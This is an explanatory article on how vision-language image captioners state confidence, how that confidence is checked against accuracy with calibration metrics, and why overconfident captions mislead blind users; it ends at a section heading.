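# Stated Confidence in AI Image Captions: How Well It Matches Accuracy and How It Misleads Users

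## Image captioners and the confidence they state

An image captioner is a system that describes images in words. Most captioners now use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. People who are blind or have low vision use captioners to identify food, toiletries and other household items. Some captioners also indicate how likely the description is to be correct, using a percentage, a score or a phrase such as "I think". This is the captioner's stated confidence, which research papers usually call verbalized confidence.

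Suppose a blind man photographs a plastic bottle from the cupboard under his sink, and his phone reads out, "I am 95% sure this is shampoo." The bottle holds bathroom cleaner. The high number makes the error worse, because a lower one might have led him to ask a neighbour or take a second photo. Whether he should trust the 95% depends on where the number came from and how often the captioner is right when it gives that number.

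### From image to words

Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual design of an image captioner. The software cuts the photo into small squares called patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A network called a vision encoder then adjusts each list based on the others, so that the list for a patch of white plastic also includes information about the cap above it. The adjusted lists are called visual tokens. A language model receives the visual tokens, followed by an instruction such as "Describe this image", which is also split into tokens, each one a word or a piece of a word.

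Current models differ in how they convert an image into input for the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a widely used open model, describes a connecting module that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists several limits on the number of visual tokens, from 70 to 1,120. At the lowest setting, the whole photo, including any fine print, has to fit into 70 tokens. One Gemma 4 model has no separate vision encoder and passes larger image patches to the language model through a single matrix multiplication.

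From there the caption grows one token at a time. The language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 262,000 of them in Gemma 4), and the software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text as input. The probability of a whole caption is the product of the steps:

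P(caption | image, instruction) = P(token 1 | image, instruction) × P(token 2 | image, instruction, token 1) × …

Suppose the caption so far is "This is a bottle of". The model might give "shampoo" a probability of 0.62, "conditioner" 0.17 and "cleaner" 0.04 (invented figures). Once the software picks "shampoo", that word becomes part of the input for every later step, which makes "for dry hair" a likely continuation whatever the label shows. This kind of error can occur at more points in a long caption, and *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports more false details in long free-form answers than in short ones.

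### Why a word can be probable when the object is absent

The 0.62 is the probability that "shampoo" comes next, not the probability that the bottle contains shampoo. It depends on the image, but also on what the model learned from text about which words follow "a bottle of". Researchers call this second influence the language prior, the model's tendency to favor words that usually go together, whatever the image shows. Ordinary training does little to limit it. The usual training objective rewards correct prediction of the next token, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that it does not reward keeping the image content that the visual tokens carried at the start.

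An object hallucination occurs when a caption names an object that is not in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, tested captioners of the time and found at least one hallucinated object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions on their main test set, depending on the system. One photo showed a plate of food but no fork, and its caption was "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork." To trace the error, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the word model's top prediction was "fork".

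The same thing happens in modern VLMs, which contain far stronger language models. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the VLM LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. It produced "seven" both with the picture and without it. They also collected cases where LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated when asked whether an object was present, and tested its vision encoder alone on the same images. The encoder's output was enough to answer 83% of these questions correctly. Removing the image also changed the model's word probabilities much less for hallucinated answers than for other answers. So the visual information had often reached the model but had little effect on its words. LLaVA-1.5 is now an old model, and these questions were about single objects, whereas captions are free-form.

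Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, found a similar pattern in somewhat newer models with a fill-in-the-blank task. One image shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the text is "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A VLM may fill in "volleyball". The experimenters took cases where a model saw the image but kept the wrong word it had chosen from the text alone, and asked it simpler questions about the same pictures. Gemma 3 4B did well on questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?" (92.9% correct) and "Are the women playing soccer?" (87.5%), but got only 16.1% right on questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?" Some of the high scores may reflect a tendency to answer yes, which is correct for the first two kinds of question but wrong for the last. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because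 the same model scored 59.8% on the last kind in cases where it had corrected its first guess after seeing the image.

Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, note that a claim can get a high probability because it is linguistically plausible, even when the image offers little evidence for it. A claim here is one checkable statement in a caption, such as "there is a dog" or "the cup is red". To separate these influences, they score the same claim with the photo and with a blank input, then take the difference between the two log-probabilities. If "This is a bottle of shampoo" is almost as probable with the blank, the photo contributed almost nothing. They describe the difference as evidence relative to the blank, not as a measure of whether the claim is correct.

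### Four forms of confidence

The man with the bottle could have met the captioner's confidence, or the lack of any, in four forms:

- a number the model writes: "I am 95% sure this is shampoo."
- a number the software computes from the model's internal confidence and attaches to the caption: "Shampoo (95%)."
- a hedge, meaning a word or phrase that signals doubt without a number: "This is possibly shampoo."
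- a flat assertion: "This is a bottle of shampoo."

Through a screen reader the two numbers sound nearly identical. They come from different places.

An image captioner generates its stated confidence as part of the caption. It produces "95" the same way it produces "shampoo", by picking tokens that are probable given everything before them. Gemma 4's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so that model writes "9" and then "5". This procedure doesn't require measuring the chance of error first. A model that has learned from its training text that "95%" often appears between "I am" and "sure" can write "I am 95% sure" after any description.

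Some models state nearly the same confidence no matter how accurate they are. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave the small VLM Qwen2-VL-2B photos of food with four possible names each, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. He then degraded the photos with blur, compression, glare, darkness and other effects. The model was right 99% of the time on clean photos and 22% of the time on the darkest, slightly worse than guessing, but its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. Ferdous used 100 photos per condition and one wording of the request, and he acknowledges that the wording may partly explain why the confidence varied so little. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models of similar or somewhat larger size (3 to 9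 billion parameters) on questions without images. When asked for a simple percentage, they give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

A written confidence number can carry information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied where the number comes from in language models doing text-only tasks, mainly Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. They found internal activity just after the end of an answer that tracked the confidence the model was about to state. When they copied that activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer had not changed. This activity explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with only about 10% for the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Gemma's stated confidence therefore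 drew on some evaluation of the answer, and it matched accuracy reasonably well. The study does not show whether the same holds when a model describes a photo of a blurred bottle, and the Qwen2-VL result is a reason to doubt it.

Internal confidence is a measure of certainty that software computes from inside the model, rather than one the model writes. It is usually based on the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, which can be combined in several ways. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their average is 0.8 and their product is about 0.5, and a developer could defend either as the model's confidence. The result also depends on which tokens are included. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of VLMs on degraded images, averages over the answer tokens only, because including the digits of the stated confidence would mix the two signals it compares.

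In most conditions of Ferdous's test, the internal number ranked right answers above wrong ones nearly every time, while the written number did little better than chance. But on the darkest photos the internal number also became unreliable, falling by only about 6 percentage points while accuracy fell by 77. Internal confidence also reflects the language prior, since it consists of the same probabilities that produced the fork. Developers often can't get it because, as Kumaran and colleagues note, most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. Research on text-only tasks has not settled which kind of number is better in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reach opposite conclusions and shows that which number does better can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to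 Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that each number captures only part of a richer signal inside the model.

Hedges are generated text too, and developers influence how often they appear. Gemma 4's training data included examples that encourage hedging and refusals, which Google DeepMind reports improved the model's scores for factual accuracy. Hedges also have no fixed numerical value, so "possibly shampoo" might mean 30% to one listener and 70% to another.

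A caption stated without hedging gives the user no indication of whether it is reliable, and it can be very detailed. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four VLMs on photos of household products taken by blind people. One blurred photo showed a can of kidney beans. Gemini 2.5 Flash described a can of Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, including a blue logo and a picture of the fruit. Two other models described tomato soup and turkey chili. None of the three captions expressed any doubt. The models had been instructed to avoid vague language, which probably removed some hedges, but a product developer who wants crisp captions might well give the same instruction.

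### Calibration and accuracy

A captioner is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. Calibration can only be judged over many claims, so the error about the bottle of cleaner doesn't by itself show that the captioner is poorly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated captioner gets about one in twenty wrong among the claims it makes with 95% confidence.

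Accuracy is different from calibration. A captioner that recognises only six bottles in ten and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it is a poor captioner. Another that recognises nine in ten and attaches "100%" to every answer is much more useful for naming bottles, but it is overconfident, meaning that its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

The poor captioner's 60% is correct on average, but calibration alone is not enough. The figure is the same for every bottle, so users can't tell from it which four in ten are wrong. Qwen2-VL's steady figure of nearly 90% looked reasonable on clean photos because the model was nearly always right on them. Researchers therefore use separate scores for these two properties. Expected calibration error, and in part the Brier score, measure how closely confidence matches accuracy, while AUROC measures how well confidence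 separates true claims from false ones.

### Users who cannot check the picture

A sighted person who hears "95% sure this is shampoo" can check by looking at the bottle. A blind user can recognize some products by smell, weight or shape, but for others the stated confidence may be the only sign, at that moment, of whether to believe the caption.

Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly use AI captioning tools. About two-thirds said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to identify toiletries and other personal care products, and 45% said the same of medication labels. More than half rarely or never check a product caption with a sighted person. One respondent, whose husband is allergic to peaches, used a tool that misidentified canned pears as canned peaches. Users can't reliably catch such errors unaided. In an earlier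 experiment that Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants using a prototype to identify common foods noticed only half of its mistakes, even after repeated attempts.

Blind users' photos make the problem harder, because it is difficult for them to frame and focus a picture they cannot see. The best model in the product test, GPT-4.1, fell from 98% correct on good photos to 75% on photos with blur, bad framing, rotation or similar faults. Newer models may do better. But blind users often can't tell whether a photo they have just taken is flawed, so they don't know when to trust the caption less. If the captioner states 95% confidence for both kinds of photo, it will mislead them more on the flawed ones, where it fails more often.

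## How stated confidence is checked against accuracy

Checking a captioner's calibration takes many claims, just as checking a weather forecaster's takes many forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast chance was under 20%, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts separated wetter occasions from drier ones, but Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

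### The procedure

For a captioner, claims take the place of forecasts:

1. Researchers run the captioner on a set of images and save each caption with its stated confidence. The images should resemble the ones users take, blurred photos included.
2. They split each caption into claims, usually with a language model. The instructions in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) include the example "He is tall, thin, and pale", which becomes three claims, one for each adjective.
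3. A person or another model compares each claim with the image and marks it true or false.
4. The researchers group claims that have similar stated confidence. Papers call these groups bins.
5. In each group, they compare the average stated confidence with the share of claims that are true.

If a captioner gives one confidence score for an entire caption, researchers must decide whether that score applies to each claim or only to the caption as a whole.

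Tests that use questions about images avoid most of this work. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sorted VLMs' answers into ten confidence groups and compared confidence with accuracy in each. Every answer was a single claim that could be checked against the benchmark's answer key, which a free caption doesn't have.

### A worked example

Suppose a captioner makes 100 claims about objects (invented figures):

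| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | none |

In total, 65 of the 100 claims are true, while the average stated confidence is 80%. The captioner is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical axis. This captioner has points at (90, 70), (70, 60) and (50, 50). A perfectly calibrated captioner's points would all lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. From the lowest group to the highest, this captioner's stated confidence rises by 40 points but its accuracy rises by only 20, so its points rise half as steeply as the diagonal.

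Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses it alongside reliability diagrams to test image and text classifiers. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

For the example:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.15

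Averaging can hide a large gap in one group. For uses where large errors matter most, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests looking at the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which is 0.20 here. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of large language models, therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. In this measure, though, overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another.

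The Brier score needs no groups. For each claim, it takes the squared difference between the stated confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

At 90% confidence, a true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum and a false claim adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The full calculation is:

(42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.09 + 12 × 0.49 + 10 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.25

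The 18 false claims at 90% make up more than half of the total. Brier's original formula also added the squared error for the opposite outcome, so with two outcomes its score is twice today's and ranges from 0 to 2.

AUROC measures whether true claims tend to get higher confidence than false ones. It takes every possible pair of one true and one false claim, and counts a tie as half:

AUROC = P(true claim has higher confidence) + ½ × P(both have the same confidence)

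The example has 65 × 35 = 2,275 such pairs. The 42 true claims at 90% each rank above the 17 false claims at 70% or 50%, which gives 42 × 17 = 714 pairs. The 18 true claims at 70% each rank above the 5 false claims at 50%, which gives another 90. The remaining 997 pairs are ties, and each counts as half. AUROC is therefore (804 + 498.5) ÷ 2,275, or about 0.57, slightly better than guessing.

### A captioner that always says 65%

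A captioner that makes the same 100 claims but attaches "65%" to each has an ECE of 0, because all the claims fall in one group and 65% of them are correct. Its Brier score is 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.2275, which is also better than the original captioner's 0.25. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. As with the captioner that gave every bottle 60%, users can't tell from its confidence which object is wrong.

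A standard way of splitting the Brier score explains this result. The score equals a term for miscalibration, minus a term for how well stated confidence sorts claims into groups with different accuracy, plus a term that depends only on the overall share of true claims. For the original captioner that is 0.027 − 0.0045 + 0.2275 = 0.25. Its overconfidence worsens the score more than its sorting improves it. If a developer changed its stated 90% to 70% and its 70% to 60%, ECE would fall to 0 and the Brier score to 0.223, just below that of the constant captioner. AUROC would stay at 0.57, because the order of the claims would not change.

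Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a real case close to the constant captioner. They tested text-only models on factual and mathematical questions and compared calibrated stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), mostly because it stayed near the average accuracy. Agreement among samples scored twice as high for separating right answers from wrong ones and had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing by ECE alone would have favored the less informative measure.

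Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it does not measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. That seems too harsh when the user is blind. A developer can correct inflated numbers afterwards with a formula, but no formula based on the stated number alone can show which of two claims is more likely to be correct if both came with "65%".

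### Why the true chance gets the best Brier score

Suppose a claim has a chance q of being true and the captioner states p. The squared error is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The captioner's stated confidence, p, affects the expected score only through the term (p − q)², where q is the true chance that the caption is correct. This term is smallest when p = q, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 90% gives 0.25.

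Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other statement worsens the expected score, as with the Brier score. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. One example is a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated confidence p and the outcome, which is 1 if the caption is correct and 0 if it isn't. When a caption has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a captioner trained on this rule would learn to state 100% confidence.

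The remaining term, q(1 − q), depends on how predictable the claims are. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this makes scores from different sets of cases hard to compare. Captioners have this problem even when they describe the same photos, because they can make different claims about them. A captioner that outputs "there is a bottle" will usually get a better Brier score than one that tries to read the label, even though the user needs the label text.

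### What a wrong number costs

None of these scores measures how much an error harms the user. Suppose asking a sighted person takes the man with the bottle 1 unit of effort, and using the wrong product is as bad for him as 20 units of effort. If he acts on a claim that has probability p of being true, his expected loss is 20 × (1 − p). If claims stated with "98%" confidence are right 98% of the time, that loss is 0.4, less than the effort of asking, so it makes sense to trust the caption. If they are right only 70% of the time, he still hears "98%" and trusts the caption, but his expected loss is 6, six times what it would be if he asked.

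The user breaks even at 95% confidence, where acting has an expected loss of 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as asking. Miscalibration hurts him when it moves the stated confidence across that threshold. A captioner that states 98% confidence but is right 70% of the time has a gap of 28 points, and it leads him to act when he should ask. One that states 78% but is right half the time has the same gap, and ECE treats the two gaps alike, but the second does him no harm because he would ask either way.

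The same arithmetic shows why it matters whether a captioner separates the captions likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. With the captioner that always says 65%, he asks every time and pays 1 per product. Another captioner might also be right 65% of the time overall, but state 98% for half of the products and 32% for the other half, and be right at those rates. He would trust the captions in the first half and ask about the rest, at an average cost of 0.7 per product. Both captioners have an ECE of 0. Brier similarly noted that a good match between rain forecasts and outcomes does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% or 100%.

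These costs assume that a sighted person is always available and always right, and that all mistakes are equally bad. But mistaking bathroom cleaner for shampoo is worse than mistaking conditioner for it.

### What counts as a correct caption

All three scores need only a confidence and a true-or-false label for each claim. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For tasks with clear answers, they attribute this omission to convention rather than difficulty. For free-form text, they acknowledge that researchers have not settled how to define either the confidence or the label.

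Much of the difficulty in checking accuracy comes from claims that nobody can verify from the image, which papers score differently. Under the rules for human annotators in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), which cover answers about images, "This is a beach in Thailand" is an error if the photo shows a generic tropical beach, even if it is in Thailand. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) also counts unverifiable claims as false. Under the judging instructions in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), however, a claim is not a hallucination if the judge can't tell from the image whether it is true. *BalCapRL* (2026) accepts a claim if a person could point to the thing itself or to visible evidence for it, so puddles justify "the road is wet", but people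 standing together do not normally justify "they are a family".

The choice of rule can change the result a great deal. Suppose that 10 of the 18 false claims at 90% in the worked example were about shapes too dark to identify. If the judge accepts those claims, 52 of the 60 count as true instead of 42. The gap in that group shrinks from 20 points to about 3, and ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05, even though the captions and the stated confidence are the same.

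In a study of audio captioning, where a model describes a sound recording, ECE varied with the definition of a correct caption. Dunker, Menta and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Confidence Calibration for Automated Audio Captioning*, added a small network to a captioner to compute a confidence score for each caption. They compared each caption with five written by people and used three definitions of correct. One required enough matching word sequences (BLEU-4). The other two required a similarity in meaning of at least 0.6, measured with different text-comparison models and labelled FENSE and CLAP. For the same captions and confidence scores, ECE was 0.504 with BLEU-4, 0.133 with FENSE and 0.071 with CLAP.

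Dunker and colleagues conclude that similarity in meaning is a better basis for judging calibration than word matching. They have a good argument, since word matching can penalize "water flowing" when the reference caption has "liquid pouring". But a low ECE is not evidence that a definition of correctness is right. Average confidence was 64%, while 70% of captions passed the CLAP rule and 50% passed the FENSE rule, so CLAP's pass rate happened to be closer to the average confidence. A different cut-off would have changed both pass rates, and Dunker and colleagues call 0.6 "somewhat arbitrary".

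The confidence scores also did little to separate correct captions from incorrect ones. Most fell between 0.55 and 0.70, and their Brier score was 0.212, the same as a captioner would get by stating 69.5% for every caption. The study's baseline had an ECE of 0.488 only because the experimenters had fixed its confidence at 100%, which makes ECE equal to the error rate.

Under any of these definitions, the check covers only what the caption includes. Mickus and colleagues judge whether an answer is true, not whether it is complete, and *ClaimDiff-RL* treats a missing fact as an omission, not a hallucination. A caption that correctly describes a white plastic bottle but leaves out the hazard symbol can therefore get a perfect score.

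### Who judges the claims

People often disagree about errors even with written rules. Mickus and colleagues had three trained annotators mark each of 20,000 answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on whether an answer contained any error was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.57 for answers in which people had planted errors. A score of 0.41 means two annotators gave the same verdict about 70% of the time.

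Because human judging is slow, many studies use a model instead. Atabuzzaman and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label claims about birds, cars, dogs and invoices, and one person checked 372 of the labels. The two agreed on 86%, which limits what the labels can show about high confidence. Suppose the judge is wrong about 14% of true claims and 14% of false ones. If a captioner states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, the judge will mark only about 82% of its claims as true (0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14), so the captioner will appear overconfident by 13 points even though it is perfectly calibrated.

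Systematic errors are harder to correct for. A judge model may share the captioner's language prior and so accept a caption that mentions a fork when the image has none. When Mickus and colleagues used Gemma 3 as a judge, it found fewer errors in its own answers than in those of four other models. Some of that difference may be because its answers did contain fewer errors, since it was the largest of the five.

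Labels for vague claims are also inconsistent. In the labels that Atabuzzaman and colleagues took from earlier work, a claim about camaraderie among baseball players counts as false, while "The scene is set in a cozy and inviting atmosphere" counts as true for a photo of a pizza. For their own new images, they told the splitting model to drop vague claims. This makes judging easier but leaves the confidence attached to those claims unchecked.

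### Small groups and claims that share a caption

In the worked example, the 50% group looks perfectly calibrated, but it has only ten claims. If each claim had a 50% chance of being correct, the share of correct claims in a group of ten would still differ from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling, and a well-calibrated captioner can look miscalibrated on a small test.

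Stated confidence makes grouping harder because models use so few numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of large language models, found most answers at two or three values such as 95 and 100, which leaves most groups empty or nearly so. For GPT-5.2 on one set of questions, switching from 10 groups to 20 changed ECE by up to about 13% of its value. Researchers have tried several remedies:

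- *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts an equal number of answers in each group.
- *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses as many groups as possible while accuracy still rises from each group to the next.
- *ConfidenceBench* adds a smoothed version of ECE that has no hard boundaries.

When a captioner uses only a few confidence values, giving each value its own group is simpler, as in the worked example. Making the groups equal in size would require arbitrarily splitting claims with identical confidence.

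Claims from the same caption tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent claims. A single misread label, for example, can produce the three false claims "shampoo", "for dry hair" and "with argan oil". Of the 60 claims made at 90% confidence, 42 were true. If each claim came from a different photo, a captioner that was right 90% of the time would get 42 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 tests. If the claims instead came from ten captions of six claims each, and the claims in each caption were either all true or all false, then seven of the ten captions were right. The same captioner would do that badly about 7% of the time. The ECE is identical in both cases, but only the first is strong evidence of overconfidence.

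Careful researchers therefore treat the caption or photo as the unit when they estimate uncertainty, for example by resampling whole captions. Atabuzzaman and colleagues similarly measure errors by calculating the share of false claims in each caption and then averaging over captions, which prevents one very long caption from dominating the result.

### Giving a hedge a number

Researchers have to assign "possibly" a value before they can use "This is possibly shampoo" in any of the formulas. The hedge may be removed before then. Atabuzzaman and colleagues, for example, instructed the model to rewrite hedged claims as direct assertions when splitting text into claims. This makes the claims easier to judge, but researchers who want to test the hedges have to record them first. Mickus and colleagues treat the hedge and the claim separately. Their annotators never mark "it looks like" as an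 error, but they do mark the claim after it if the image doesn't support it.

Ghosh and colleagues gave each of five confidence labels, from "certain" to "no idea", a numeric value fixed without reference to the results. They had first set each label's value to the share of its claims that were true, but rejected that method as circular. If "possibly" claims are right half the time and the researchers therefore define "possibly" as 50%, the word is perfectly calibrated by construction.

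Fixed values avoid the circularity, but someone still has to choose them. If "possibly" claims are true half the time, a table that assigns the word 70% makes the captioner look overconfident by 20 percentage points, while a table that assigns it 30% makes the captioner look underconfident by the same amount. For a captioner's users, the relevant value is the probability they take the word to mean, which has to be found by surveying listeners.

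Researchers also can't determine what a model's hedges mean by asking it for a percentage. When Ghosh and colleagues had models rate their confidence on the same questions both as a number and with one of the five labels, the two ratings barely correlated (0.13, where 1 would mean the same ranking). They also let the models skip questions to avoid a penalty for a wrong answer. Models still skipped 27% of the time when they had given a confidence of 90% or more.

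## Benchmark tests of models asked how sure they are

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. To test stated confidence, researchers show a VLM an image, ask a question about it, and request both an answer and a number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is. These tests do not cover free-form captions.

### An early test with 39 photos

*Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) tested GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision in December 2023, when both were new. The researchers created Japanese Uncertain Scenes, a set of 39 photos from Japan with deliberately difficult questions. Some questions asked how many objects a photo showed, and others asked where it was taken. The photos came from private sources, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

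For a photo of five octopuses, GPT-4V answered one and Gemini Pro Vision answered two, both with 100% confidence. For a photo of a flock of more than 100 birds, GPT-4V said it could not count them and stated 0% confidence, while Gemini Pro Vision answered 100 with 80% confidence.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro introduced the net calibration error (NCE) to show the direction of miscalibration. It equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. GPT-4V was right 51% of the time with an average confidence of 63%, for an NCE of −11 points. Gemini was right 50% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, for an NCE of −38 points. For both models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was the same size as the NCE, which can only happen if no confidence group was underconfident.

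With 39 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about 16 points in either direction, so the test is good evidence that Gemini Pro Vision was overconfident but weak evidence about GPT-4V.

### Three kinds of model compared

Xuan and colleagues ran a much larger test the following year, with models from three groups:

- Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests. GPT-4.1 is one, as are most open models in the test.
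- Text-reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.
- Visual-reasoning models, which also use the image during those steps, for example by zooming in on part of it. This group had two members, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

The questions came from five existing benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has exam-style questions from many subjects, here with ten answer options each. Visual SimpleQA has short factual questions about pictures, MathVista and MathVision have mathematical problems with diagrams, and VideoMMMU has questions about educational videos. The prompt told each model to reason step by step and then give an answer and a confidence. Some of the results:

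| Model | Group | MMMU-Pro: right | MMMU-Pro: ECE | Visual SimpleQA: right | Visual SimpleQA: ECE | MathVista: right | MathVista: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | visual reasoning | 73.7% | 0.047 | 73.6% | 0.085 | 50.0% | 0.242 |
| o4-mini | visual reasoning | 68.7% | 0.174 | 66.5% | 0.069 | 48.5% | 0.388 |
| o1 | text reasoning | 70.4% | 0.245 | 70.6% | 0.145 | 46.7% | 0.474 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | text reasoning | 55.2% | 0.312 | 45.5% | 0.365 | 44.7% | 0.438 |
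| GPT-4.1 | instruction-tuned | 65.0% | 0.321 | 67.1% | 0.275 | 47.9% | 0.485 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | instruction-tuned | 53.8% | 0.392 | 49.6% | 0.371 | 49.9% | 0.466 |

Most instruction-tuned and text-reasoning models had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 on most benchmarks, mainly because they were overconfident. On MathVision, GPT-4.1 was right 43% of the time and had an ECE of 0.535. If it was overconfident in every confidence group, adding its ECE to its accuracy gives an average stated confidence of about 96%. The same calculation gives about 67% for o3, which was right 56% of the time and had an ECE of 0.111.

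Higher accuracy explains only part of o3's advantage in calibration. On MMMU-Pro, o1 was just 3 points less accurate than o3, but its ECE was five times as large. On MathVista, o3 and Qwen2.5-VL 72B were equally accurate, but Qwen's ECE was nearly twice as large. So o3 stated lower confidence where it was failing. Its ECE of 0.242 on MathVista is still poor, however.

It is less clear that visual reasoning is the cause. Both models in that group come from one company, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it has not published enough about their training to explain the difference. The two models also differ in calibration. On MathVision, o4-mini's ECE was 0.327, three times that of o3. Reasoning in text alone brought a smaller and less consistent benefit. OpenAI's o1 had a lower ECE than GPT-4.1 on every benchmark, but the reasoning version of Kimi-VL, an open model, was better calibrated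 than the instruction-tuned version on MMMU-Pro (ECE of 0.433 against 0.492) and worse on Visual SimpleQA (0.476 against 0.421).

### The same problem as an image and as text

A high ECE on picture questions could mean that a model has trouble with the subject, with the picture or with judging its own answers. Xuan and colleagues separated the first two causes with IsoBench, which presents the same content as an image and as text. A mathematical function appears as a graph or as a formula, and a chess game as a picture of the board or as a list of moves.

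Nearly all the models were better calibrated on text than on images. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text, o1 had 0.265 and 0.109, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B had 0.431 and 0.200. The gap was widest in mathematics, where Qwen's ECE was 0.353 with graphs and 0.008 with formulas. The formulas were easy for these models, so high confidence was justified. They made many more mistakes with graphs but often still stated high confidence.

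The exception was o3, which showed no consistent penalty for images. Its overall ECE was 0.037 for images and 0.081 for text. With images, its calibration was better in science and algorithms but slightly worse in mathematics and games. Even o3 lost accuracy and calibration in a separate test where the question itself was part of the picture, as in a screenshot.

### Objects that are not in the picture

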